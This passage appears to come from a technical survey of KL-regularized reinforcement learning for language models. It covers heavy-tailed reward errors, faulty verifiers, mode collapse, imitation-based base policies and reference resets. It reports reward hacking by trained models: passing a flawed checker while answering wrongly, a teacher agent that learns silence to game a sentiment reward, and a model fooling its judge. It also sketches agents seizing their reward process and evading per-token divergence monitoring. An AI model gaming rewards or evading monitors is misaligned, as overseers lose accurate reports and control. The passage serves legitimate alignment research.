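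Optimization works much better when the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility. Because $e^{\alpha U} = e^{\alpha V}e^{\alpha X}$, tilting acts on $V$ and $X$ separately, and true utility has the same distribution as if the designers had optimized $V$ directly at the same $\alpha$. The covariance of $V$ and $U$ equals the variance of $V$, so raising $\alpha$ never lowers expected true utility. If $V$ and $X$ are both standard normal, $\alpha = 2$ raises expected true utility by 2 and the expected proxy reward by 4, at a divergence of 4 nats, half of which comes from shifting the error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if $V$ has no upper limit, its expected value grows without limit as $\beta \to 0$. This requires tails that shrink faster than every exponential, because with an exponential tail the tilted policy is undefined beyond some finite $\alpha$.

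### Thresholds, tests and caveats

Replacing the KL penalty with an acceptance threshold doesn't solve the problem of heavy tails. The paper also considers an agent that picks at random among answers with $U$ above a threshold $t$, as a satisficer would. If the error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, expected true utility returns to the base policy's average as $t$ rises. With the distributions in the table, it is about 1.1 for answers that score above 4, 0.3 for those above 10 and 0.03 for those above 100. A moderate threshold selects for true utility as well as error, but nearly every answer that passes a very high one does so because of a huge error. Quantilizers with a very small $q$ have the same weakness, although their limit on expected cost still holds.

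Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy-tailed rewards, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed, except that the results for Starling on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one they found was so improbable under the Llama model that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out rarer and more extreme errors.

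Light tails alone don't explain Gao and colleagues' results, since light-tailed, independent errors would never make true utility fall. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that errors depend on true utility: answers that the proxy overrates most may also have features that people dislike. Their own example shows that it isn't enough for errors to average zero at every level of quality. Suppose true utility is standard normal, but only answers with utility between −1 and 1 have errors, which are normally distributed with a larger spread. Nearly all very high scores then come from these middling answers, so a rising threshold can't push average utility above 1 in the limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but higher-utility answers within the range pass more easily, which brings it to 1.)

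A language model with a maximum output length can write only finitely many texts, so its rewards are bounded and can't be strictly heavy-tailed. The theorem is still relevant if the distribution behaves like a heavy-tailed one up to very large values. Bounded rewards guarantee that a tilted policy exists, but not that it is good, as the flawed answer with a reward of 20 shows. Clipping rewards can also introduce errors. For example, it might give a stock-trading agent the same reward for a large loss as for an enormous one, leaving the agent no incentive to prefer the smaller loss.

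*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) instead bases the penalty on Rényi divergence, a family of measures that can give more weight to large probability ratios. It proves that, at any fixed divergence, the proxy reward stays finite for a broad class of heavy tails. For example, the policy in the last row of the table has a KL divergence of 0.0007 nats, but its $\chi^2$ divergence, which is closely related to Rényi divergence, is about $10^{26}$. Such a stronger penalty prevents the proxy reward from growing without bound, but it doesn't ensure that the remaining gain is a gain in true utility.

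### A limit on distance, not direction

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) bounds how much training can change the probability of accepted errors when an automatic checker accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. Suppose training starts at the reference model, which passes the check with probability $p_0$, and follows the exact gradient of the pass rate minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. This objective starts at $p_0$ and never falls, and the pass rate cannot exceed 1, so the divergence cannot exceed $(1-p_0)/\beta$. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of accepted errors then changes by at most the square root of half the divergence.

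If the reference model passes 60% of the time, $\beta = 10$ limits the KL divergence from it to 0.04 nats, so the probability of accepted errors can change by at most 14 percentage points. At $\beta = 0.001$, the value in Han and colleagues' runs, the limit is 400 nats, which allows any change in that probability.

Even a tight limit applies equally to increases and decreases. The checker and the penalty would be the same if the correct answers and the accepted errors were swapped, so training would proceed the same way. An update that reduces errors would therefore reduce correct answers in the swapped case. Moya and colleagues conclude that no method based only on the checker's verdicts can guarantee fewer errors without losing correct answers, and that developers need some independent information about correctness.

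In one experiment, researchers trained a small Qwen model to replace digits according to given rules, using a checker that looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending. The model first learned from a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the checker accepted, and 40% answers that it rejected. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the model passed the check on 99.4% of new prompts but answered only 2.2% correctly. When the researchers checked whether a random quarter of the accepted answers were fully correct and used the results to adjust training, 95.2% of the model's answers were correct.

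The tilted policy would not have failed this way. Correct answers and accepted errors earn the same reward, so tilting preserves the ratio of their probabilities under the starting model. If that model reproduced the mixture, the tilted policy would be correct about half the time. The near-total loss of correct answers came from the path training took, and a strong enough KL penalty would have opposed it.

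Training can also change the policy for the better, and the penalty then does harm by undoing the change. In an experiment from *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training had reduced the share of errors among accepted answers by about 10 percentage points compared with the base model. Raising $\beta$ to 0.3 returned that share to the base model's level, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

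## Pass-or-fail rewards and the loss of variety

In training on mathematics and code, an answer usually earns a reward of 1 if it passes an automatic check and 0 if it fails. With only two reward levels, the tilted policy has a simpler form, and at high $\alpha$ it approaches a distribution over the passing answers rather than a single best answer.

### The filtered policy as the maximizing limit

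Let $A$ be the base model's pass rate on a prompt. Tilting multiplies the base probability of each passing answer by $e^\alpha$ and leaves failing answers alone, so $Z_\alpha = 1 - A + Ae^\alpha$ and

$$\pi_\alpha(y) \;=\; \begin{cases} \pi_0(y)\,\dfrac{e^\alpha}{1-A+Ae^\alpha} & \text{if } y \text{ passes}\\[2ex] \pi_0(y)\,\dfrac{1}{1-A+Ae^\alpha} & \text{if } y \text{ fails} \end{cases}$$

All passing answers become more likely by the same factor, so their relative odds don't change. As $\alpha \to \infty$, this factor approaches $1/A$ and the probability of failing goes to zero. The limit is the filtered policy $\pi_\infty$, which is the base policy conditioned on passing.

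The maximizing limit is therefore also a satisficer, since any passing answer is good enough. The policy is a quantilizer with $q = A$ as well, so no answer becomes more than $1/A$ times as likely as under the base policy. This bound holds at every $\alpha$, because the factor multiplying a passing answer's probability rises toward $1/A$ as $\alpha$ grows. With graded rewards, the factor can grow to one over the base probability of the single best answer, which is enormous for a long text. The bound is still weak on hard prompts, where $A$ is tiny, and wrong answers that pass a faulty check gain probability by the same factor as correct ones.

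*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) proves the convergence and gives its exact rate. The largest difference between the tilted and filtered policies in the probability of any event equals the tilted policy's failure rate. Once the tilted policy passes 99% of the time, the probability it gives to any event is within one percentage point of the filtered policy's.

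### The inverse temperature needed for a pass rate

Tilting multiplies the odds of passing by $e^\alpha$. If $\mu$ is the new pass rate and $\mathrm{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, taking logarithms gives

$$\alpha \;=\; \mathrm{logit}(\mu) - \mathrm{logit}(A)$$

The KL divergence depends only on the two pass rates:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\alpha\,\|\,\pi_0) \;=\; \mu\log\frac{\mu}{A} + (1-\mu)\log\frac{1-\mu}{1-A}$$

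For a base model that passes 10% of the time, the formulas give these values:

| Pass rate $\mu$ | $\alpha$ | Factor for each passing answer | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 2.2 | 5 | 0.51 |
| 90% | 4.4 | 9 | 1.76 |
| 99% | 6.8 | 9.9 | 2.22 |
| 99.9% | 9.1 | 9.99 | 2.29 |
| 100% | $\infty$ | 10 | 2.30 |

The divergence never exceeds $\log(1/A)$, here about 2.3 nats, and the policy hardly changes once $\alpha$ passes about 7. Raising $\alpha$ from 10 to 1,000 changes the probability of any event by at most 0.04 percentage points, so in theory a very small KL coefficient does not reduce the variety of correct answers.

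### Why training can collapse onto a few answers

Trained models nevertheless lose variety, often severely. Researchers call this mode collapse. Dymetman's explanation starts from the fact that all policies whose outputs always pass earn the same reward, however little those outputs vary.

The KL penalty breaks the tie in favor of the filtered policy, but only by a small margin. Suppose the base model passes 10% of the time and one particular passing answer has a base probability of one in a million. A policy that always gives that answer has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the base model, compared with 2.3 for the filtered policy. At $\beta = 0.001$, the extra 11.5 nats add a penalty of 0.0115 units of reward. A varied policy that fails more than about 1.2% of the time therefore has a lower free energy than one that always repeats the same correct answer.

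A network that could represent the filtered policy would never face this trade, since it could have full variety and a perfect pass rate together. Dymetman argues that real networks usually can't. To write the filtered policy one token at a time, a model has to choose token $t$ after partial text $s$ with probability

$$\pi_\infty(t\mid s) \;=\; \pi_0(t\mid s)\;\frac{P_0(\text{pass}\mid st)}{P_0(\text{pass}\mid s)}$$

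where $P_0$ is the base model's chance of passing from that point on. The network must in effect know this chance at every branch. Memorizing a single correct answer takes only one right token at each position. For some base models and quite simple checks, no standard model that writes token by token can match the filtered policy at all.

When the ideal policy is unavailable, a high $\alpha$ favors whichever available policy passes most often. Dymetman illustrates this with five possible answers, three of which pass, and two candidate policies. The first is the filtered policy with 7% of its probability moved to failing answers, so it passes 93% of the time. The second passes 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on one answer. The first is far closer to the filtered policy, yet the second has the higher free energy above $\alpha \approx 16$, because its extra five percentage points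 of passing then outweigh its extra 0.78 nats of KL divergence.

The earlier three-token experiment, in which the network chose the last token without seeing the first, shows the same tradeoff in actual training. The base policy has an entropy of 3.1 nats, about as much variety as 22 equally likely sequences. The filtered policy has 2.0 nats, about as much as seven. At $\alpha = 2$ the trained policy is still spread over about 19 sequences, but its entropy falls to 1.1 nats at $\alpha = 5$, 0.22 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.04 at $\alpha = 100$, where it produces 000 more than 99% of the time. The six passing sequences other than 000, 111 and 222 make up about half of the filtered policy, but the trained policy almost never produces them at $\alpha = 100$.

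Preserving variety kept this network's pass rate low, though. Dymetman also computed the policy within the network's reach that best covers the filtered policy, by minimizing $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\infty\,\|\,\pi)$. That policy passes only 39% of the time, barely more than the base policy's 35%. Anyone who wants correct answers from such a restricted network has some reason to accept a loss of variety.

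Dymetman presents the mechanism as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem. The unrestricted network mentioned earlier also collapsed, so the restriction on the network is not the whole cause. Starting that network from a solution at moderate $\alpha$ made it collapse much less, so the collapse is partly due to the path training takes.

### Training toward the filtered policy with other divergences

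Training with a KL penalty minimizes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\alpha)$, which mainly penalizes the model for giving answers that are unlikely under the tilted policy. The filtered policy can't be the target for this direction of the divergence. A language model always has some chance of failing and the filtered policy has none, so the divergence would be infinite for every model.

The opposite direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\infty\,\|\,\pi)$, is finite and penalizes omissions. Kruszewski and colleagues trained models with a family of divergences between the two. The family's parameter, here called the order, is 0 for the direction that penalizes omissions and approaches 1 for the usual one. When the order is close to 1, the training updates are nearly those of plain reward maximization.

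They tested the family on theorem proving in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek prover on about 10,000 problems, then had it attempt each of 200 new problems 256 times. The table gives the average success rate of a single attempt, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, and the entropy of the lemmas used in the proofs.

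| Training | One attempt | 256 attempts | Entropy of lemmas (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
| GRPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |
| Order 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% | 3.90 |
| Order 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| Order 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
| Order 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |

GRPO without a penalty made single attempts much more reliable, but the base model overtook it by the 16th attempt. It made many problems of medium difficulty easy, but could no longer solve some hard problems within 256 attempts. On one problem that Kruszewski and colleagues examined, it wrote the same proof in all 16 attempts. Lowering the order recovered the lost coverage but lost part of the gain in reliability.

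The differences at the top of the coverage column are small. Half a percentage point is one problem, so order 0.25 solved three more problems than GRPO with a penalty. A version of GRPO with extra reward for unlikely proofs reached 67.7% on one attempt and 86.0% on 256, slightly better than order 0.9, so changing the divergence is not the only remedy. The evidence comes from one task and one base model.

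The penalized run also provides evidence about $\alpha$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal tilted policy would solve a problem 99.6% of the time even if the base model solved it only once in a hundred attempts. The trained model averaged 60.7%. Some shortfall is expected because these were new problems, but the penalty evidently preserved variety by keeping the model near its starting point, well short of the tilted policy.

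### Whether the optimum itself lacks variety

Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to how training approaches the target, which they consider sound. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to the target itself, finding that under common settings even a perfectly trained model would concentrate on a few answers.

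One reason applies to graded rewards. At $\beta = 0.001$, a difference of 0.1 in reward between two answers that the base model finds equally likely becomes odds of about $10^{43}$ to 1. The other applies to pass-or-fail rewards. If the base model writes one correct answer a thousand times as often as another, so does the tilted policy at every $\alpha$, and lowering $\beta$ never helps the rarer one. Replacing the penalty with $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ doesn't help either, because equal rewards still leave the base odds unchanged. (Kruszewski and colleagues reverse a different divergence, the one between the trained policy and its target.)

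To demonstrate this, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to produce a random integer that is either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either answer. Across several values of $\beta$ and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the two integers. Most settled on 1, which the base model already favored.

Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the reward. It picks a good answer $z$ that the base model finds likely and gives every answer $y$ above a quality threshold the reward

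$$U(z) + \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\frac{\pi_0(z)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Rarer answers get a larger bonus, and after tilting, all good answers have the same probability as $z$. On the integer task, many runs then gave 1 and 2 about equally often. The effect was weaker on open-ended questions. The average number of clearly different answers was 4.14 with the ordinary KL penalty and 3.96 with GRPO, a difference within the margin of error. With the reversed penalty, the average was 4.62.

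MARA's target is again a satisficer, but it gives all acceptable answers equal probability, regardless of how likely each is under the base policy. This is plainly desirable for two integers, but it may not be for long texts. Clumsy or padded correct answers vastly outnumber natural ones, so such a policy would almost always write a clumsy or padded one.

### Preference collapse

The same two effects distort answers to questions of taste, where no check can determine the right answer. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case, in which a model practically ignores a minority view, "preference collapse". They want a model's answers to match how people's preferences are split, at least on questions without a single correct answer.

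Suppose 51% of people prefer coffee to tea and the reward model captures this exactly, with a reward difference of 0.04. If the base model suggests each drink equally often, the tilted policy suggests coffee 60% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$ and 98% at $\beta = 0.01$. At $\beta = 0.001$, the odds in favor of coffee exceed $10^{17}$ to 1. The base model's bias also persists. If people are evenly split but the base model suggests coffee 80% of the time, the tilted policy does too, at any $\beta$. Better preference data would not correct either distortion, because the reward model is already perfect in both cases.

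Xiao and colleagues prove that replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of weight 1 gives a policy proportional to $e^U$, which matches the reward model's preferences exactly. But applying this directly to a 1.3-billion-parameter model produced unnatural text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing among at each step, was 2,344, compared with 7 for ordinary RLHF. They then restricted the method to responses that resemble natural language. The KL divergence between the model's answers and the reward model's preferences fell from 1.16 to 0.68 for the small model and from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B. Soft Preference Learning avoids unnatural text differently, by keeping a separate penalty for text that is unlikely under the base model.

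### Optimum or training

All these accounts use the same formula for the tilted policy and agree that it keeps the base odds between answers with equal rewards. They disagree partly about what variety means. Kruszewski and colleagues count the filtered policy as fully varied because it discards no correct answer. GX-Chen and colleagues require every good answer to be likely, which the filtered policy achieves only if the base policy did.

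The problems seen in practice seem to come mostly from training. The tilted policy does at least as well as the base model on every problem, so it can't account for the fall from 86.5% to 81.0% in the Lean experiment. Nor can it explain why a few runs in the integer experiment evidently settled on 2, the less likely answer under the base model, because it never reverses the order of two equally rewarded answers. GX-Chen and colleagues' argument explains why perfect training would not add variety, but it doesn't explain why actual training removes so much of it.

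*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward pushes the model toward collapse, while the KL penalty only counteracts that pressure. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that common answers don't gain probability just because the model samples them more often. This explanation fits the earlier example, in which ordinary gradient steps increased the odds between two correct answers from 4:1 to about 30:1.

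The usual direction of the divergence may matter less than Kruszewski and colleagues suggest. In *Beyond Normalization*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) train a model to satisfy the tilted-policy formula directly, learning $Z_\alpha$ alongside the policy and using the latest version of the model as the base. On average, their updates reduce the same divergence as KL-penalized training. They report scores up to 29% higher than GRPO's on single attempts at AIME problems, and up to 14% higher when the model has many attempts. But their method also concentrates on problems the model solves about half the time and reuses earlier correct answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of matching the tilted policy.

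## What the base policy contributes and where it fails

The tilted policy multiplies base probabilities, so predicting a model's behavior requires knowing its base policy as well as $\alpha$. Developers who use a KL penalty for safety rely on the base policy to make bad behavior rare. That protection weakens if the base policy only imitates people the developers trust, or if the developers keep replacing it during training.

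### Rare outcomes under a divergence budget

Suppose an outcome has probability $p$ under the base policy and $r$ under a new policy that is at most $K$ nats away. Treating all other outcomes as one can only lower the KL divergence, so

$$r\log\frac{r}{p}+(1-r)\log\frac{1-r}{1-p}\;\le\;K$$

When $p$ is tiny, $r\log(1/p)$ is by far the largest term on the left, which limits $r$ to roughly $K/\log(1/p)$. The other terms can lower the left side by at most $\log 2$, so $r$ never exceeds $(K+\log 2)/\log(1/p)$.

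This is a weak limit because the logarithm grows slowly. The table shows how likely an outcome can become within 2 nats. The fourth column gives the $\alpha$ at which the tilted policy reaches that probability if the outcome earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0.

| Base probability | Highest probability within 2 nats | Estimate $2/\log(1/p)$ | $\alpha$ required | Highest probability with $\chi^2$ divergence of 6.4 |
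|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 18% | 14% | 12 | 1 in 400 |
| $10^{-12}$ | 8.3% | 7.2% | 25 | 1 in 400,000 |
| $10^{-24}$ | 3.9% | 3.6% | 52 | 1 in 400 billion |

Under the KL budget, an outcome that the base policy would produce once in a trillion trillion attempts can still happen about once in 25. The last column uses as its budget the $\chi^2$ divergence of a quantilizer that is 2 nats from its base policy. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) proves that the highest reachable probability shrinks like $1/\log(1/p)$ under a KL budget but like $\sqrt{p}$ under a $\chi^2$ budget.

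Fixing the inverse temperature $\alpha$ protects better against rare outcomes than fixing a budget of nats, provided that rewards are bounded. *SAGE* (2026) proves that if the outcomes that earn any reward have total base probability $p$, and none earns more than $R$, tilting changes the probability of any event by at most $(e^{\alpha R}-1)\,p$. At $\alpha = 12.3$, which raises the one-in-a-million outcome to 18%, the one-in-a-trillion outcome reaches only about one in 4.5 million. A fixed budget doesn't give this protection, because $\alpha$ rises until the policy has used all the nats. *SAGE* treats the bound as a problem because it also keeps a model from learning to succeed at tasks where the base policy rarely does.

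Outcomes with zero probability under the base policy also have zero probability under the KL-regularized policy. This would be a strong guarantee if developers could obtain a base policy that gave dangerous actions zero probability.

### Imitating people is not the same as being limited to what they do

Cohen and colleagues argue that a base policy learned by imitation can't give that guarantee. They distinguish the base policy $\pi_0$ from the trusted policy $\tau$, which is the behavior of the people $\pi_0$ learned to predict. Developers want the final policy $\pi$ to stay close to $\tau$, but they can only penalize its distance from $\pi_0$.

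Closeness to $\pi_0$ doesn't imply closeness to $\tau$, because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose people never take a certain action, and a model trained to imitate them takes it 1% of the time. The model is a good imitator by the usual measure, since $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi_0)$ is 0.01 nats. If further training doesn't change the model, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ is zero, yet $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$ is infinite. An optimizer with a KL budget of 2 nats could take the action 58% of the time.

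A careful imitator has a good reason to leave that 1%. In a situation unlike any in its data, it can't be sure what people would do, so it should spread some probability over many possibilities. Cohen and colleagues add that an imitator that follows Occam's razor should be especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviors. Maximizing reward is simple in this sense, because a short program can describe it.

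### The theorem on novel situations

They make this precise with Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of Bayesian prediction. The predictor considers every computable hypothesis about how the actions arose and gives each program of $n$ bits a prior weight of $2^{-n}$. Let $\ell(\cdot)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies something, and let $h$ be the history so far. Suppose an event $E$ has just happened for the first time. Then for any value $v$ below the highest achievable expected utility, some policy has an expected utility above $v$ and satisfies

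$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\;<\;\big[\,\ell(U)+\ell(E)+\ell\big(v\,\pi_0(h)\big)+d\,\big]\log 2$$

Both the utility and the divergence cover the rest of the agent's life. The constant $d$ is the length of some general-purpose code, and the third term specifies a number that tells the search for a good policy when to stop. (The printed theorem divides by $\log 2$ instead of multiplying, which is also true but looser than what the proof establishes.)

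The proof pairs every hypothesis about people with a modified copy. The copy makes the same predictions as the original until $E$ happens, then searches for a policy worth more than $v$ and predicts that policy's actions. The extra instructions take $\Delta$ bits, the sum in the brackets, so the copy's prior weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's. Because $E$ has never happened before, the two have made identical predictions, and past data cannot change their relative weight. When $E$ happens, at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the predictor's total weight therefore supports the reward-seeking policy, so the KL divergence of that policy from the predictor is at most $\Delta\log 2$ nats.

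If the extra instructions took 100 bits, for example, switching would add at most 69 nats of divergence in total, however long the agent then acts. Over a million actions, that averages 0.00007 nats per action, which a developer monitoring divergence per action would hardly notice. A fixed penalty per nat has the same weakness when rewards accumulate. If switching gains 0.1 in reward at each of 1,000 steps, the total gain of 100 exceeds the penalty whenever $\alpha$ is above 0.69.

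An agent that starts in a familiar situation can copy the base policy, using none of its budget, until something new happens. More training data makes the simplest remaining new event more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The safe budget grows just as slowly.

The theorem is alarming only if near-maximal reward is dangerous, for example if an agent could get it by taking control of the process that assigns its reward. Errors in the reward can do harm even when the base policy is sound, but here the imitation gives the optimizer another way to reach them.

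Replacing KL divergence with another measure would not necessarily help. Cohen and colleagues show that limiting total variation, the largest change in the probability of any event, does worse than limiting KL divergence, even when the base policy is a perfect copy of $\tau$. The best policy under a total variation limit raises the probability of only the reward-maximizing actions, including ones that people would never take.

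### The silent teacher

Another experiment tested for the same effect in a real model. An agent played a teacher in a conversation with a student. The agent's base policy was Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model without instruction tuning, which also wrote the student's lines. The reward was a sentiment classifier's rating of each student reply, from 0 to 1. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune. Once the agent found a rewarding strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. The researchers therefore built a cap of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation into the policy. They trained three agents with the 20-nat cap and four with the 10-nat cap, and discarded one of the four because it had gained too little reward.

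The agents learned to say nothing, because a silent teacher tends to get an empty reply from the student, which counts as neutral and earns 0.5. With 20 nats, the agent used much of its budget early on to establish the pattern, after which the base model predicted more silence. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, the agent moved toward silence but couldn't enforce it.

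GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and usually rated the less optimized teacher as better. It rated the base model above the 10-nat agent in 85% of comparisons and above the 20-nat agent in 89%, and it rated the 10-nat agent above the 20-nat agent in 82%.

Doubling the conversation's length while keeping the total budget the same halved the average divergence per token. But silence remained about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch total divergence instead of divergence per token.

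The experiment supports part of the theory. Ten nats is enough to turn a pattern with a base probability of one in 22,000 into a certainty. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations of this kind has a teacher who keeps saying nothing, though they have not measured this in the training data. If they are right, the agent was further from human conversation than from the base model. Silence was also simple for reasons unrelated to the reward, so the experiment did not test whether reward-maximizing policies are simple in general.

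The theorem relies on Solomonoff induction, which no computer can carry out and which real language models only roughly resemble. It also assumes one uninterrupted run with a single budget, whereas a chatbot that starts afresh with every prompt has less chance to wait for a novel event. The theorem applies better to an agent that works on one task for a long time and remembers what has happened.

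### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis assigns it. These minimums usually sum to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person what to do.

Suppose two equally plausible hypotheses remain. One gives three actions probabilities of 90%, 10% and 0%, and the other gives them 70%, 25% and 5%. A Bayesian imitator averages the two and takes the third action 2.5% of the time, which an optimizer with a KL budget of 2 nats could raise to about 70%. The pessimistic imitator gives the actions 70%, 10% and 0% and asks for help the other 20% of the time. An optimizer that starts from this policy can't take the third action with any finite KL budget.

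If the true policy $\tau$ is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action more probability than $\tau$ does, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)\;\le\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

A budget measured from the imitator is then at least as strict as the same budget measured from the people. Developers can raise the probability that the set always contains $\tau$ as high as they want by including less probable hypotheses, but more hypotheses mean more requests for help. These requests become rare over time, since the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum. Cohen and colleagues summarize the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

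Nobody knows how to build this imitator for a language model. A collection of separately trained models might approximate the set of hypotheses, but the researchers hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, because it could miss an important hypothesis. They also accept that the method would limit how far an AI system could surpass people.

In a forum discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one commenter pressed this last point, arguing that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. People can recognize a cure for malaria as good even if they would never have thought of the steps that led to it. This limitation is serious, and any method that relies on the base policy for safety shares it to some degree, because a rule that excludes unfamiliar actions also excludes beneficial ones.

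Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, make the agent cautious through its beliefs about reward instead. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers a large negative reward possible. After a long run of high rewards, it has much to lose from an untested scheme, and it hands control to a safe mentor when its predicted value drops.

### Resetting the reference model

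The discussion so far has assumed that the base policy stays fixed during training. Some developers instead reset it to the latest version of the model, for reasons unrelated to safety. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that in long runs the KL term can come to dominate the training objective, which shrinks the updates. Resetting the base policy returns the KL term to zero and lets the model continue to improve.

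As in the earlier four-action example, $k$ ideal rounds at the same $\alpha$ add up to a single tilt of the original model at $k\alpha$. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the resulting policy's expected reward is within $\frac{1}{k\alpha}\log C$ of the maximum, where $C$ is the average number of base-model samples needed to find a best answer. This is essentially Braun and Ortega's bound with $k\alpha$ in place of $\alpha$. With enough resets, the expected reward therefore approaches the maximum even under a very strong penalty. If $C$ is 100 and $\alpha$ is 1, the shortfall is at most 0.46 after 10 rounds and 0.046 after 100.

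Behavior can therefore change greatly even when the coefficient stays constant. In the earlier example of a flawed answer with a base probability of one in a million and a proxy reward of 20, suppose developers train at a cautious $\alpha = 0.1$ and reset the reference after every round.

| Round | Total $\alpha$ | Share of flawed answers | Divergence from the latest reference (nats) | Divergence from the original model (nats) |
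|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0007% | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.9% | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 12% | 0.13 | 1.45 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 48% | 0.40 | 6.13 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 87% | 0.32 | 11.61 |

No round moves the policy more than about 0.4 nats from its current reference. The first seven rounds add up to only 0.6 nats, although the policy ends up 6.1 nats from where it started. Developers would need to keep the original model and measure from it to see the change.

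Some methods reset the reference implicitly. Huang and colleagues show that the algorithms behind the Kimi models do this, because each update fits the log ratio between the new policy and the one before it to the reward. Inverse temperature can therefore accumulate even in training that uses no separate reference model.

### Resets compared with a weaker penalty

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, resets beat a lower $\beta$ on true reward. The experiments used summaries of Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as a proxy for true utility. The table shows how often this reward model preferred each model's summaries to the reference summaries.

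| Model | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For Pythia 1B, the researchers compared resetting the reference at $\beta = 0.3$ with keeping it fixed at $\beta = 0.06$. In the ideal case, five rounds of resets should match the fixed run. The two runs had similar proxy rewards after 1,200 steps, but no fixed coefficient they tried reached as high a true reward as resets did.

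They also tried keeping the original reference and lowering the coefficient to $\beta/i$ in round $i$, which gave each round the same ideal policy as with resets. This did better than a constant coefficient but worse than resets. They suggest that a reset keeps the policy near the good region found in the previous round, whereas a weaker pull toward the original model does not.

To test their explanation that resets lead to flatter regions, they measured how much the reward dropped when they slightly perturbed the model's parameters. Within each round, the reward rose quickly and leveled off. The gradient and this sensitivity shrank only after that, along with the proxy's errors on the model's own answers. The next round therefore began where the proxy was more accurate. This fits their finding that longer rounds worked better, though they settled on 200 steps because 400 took too much computation.

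They also compared resets with their gradient penalty, which replaces the KL term. On an instruction-following test, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with this penalty won 59.2% of comparisons, compared with 52.8% for an ordinary KL penalty, 49.2% for resets and 44.2% for none of these. Resets did worse here than the ordinary KL penalty with its fixed reference, so their advantage on summaries doesn't carry over to every task.

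The gradient penalty made more difference when a small language model judged answers to grade-school math problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter model started at 37.5% accuracy. Without a penalty, it learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell to 1.9%. It reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with the gradient penalty. The researchers had not tuned either penalty's strength for this task.

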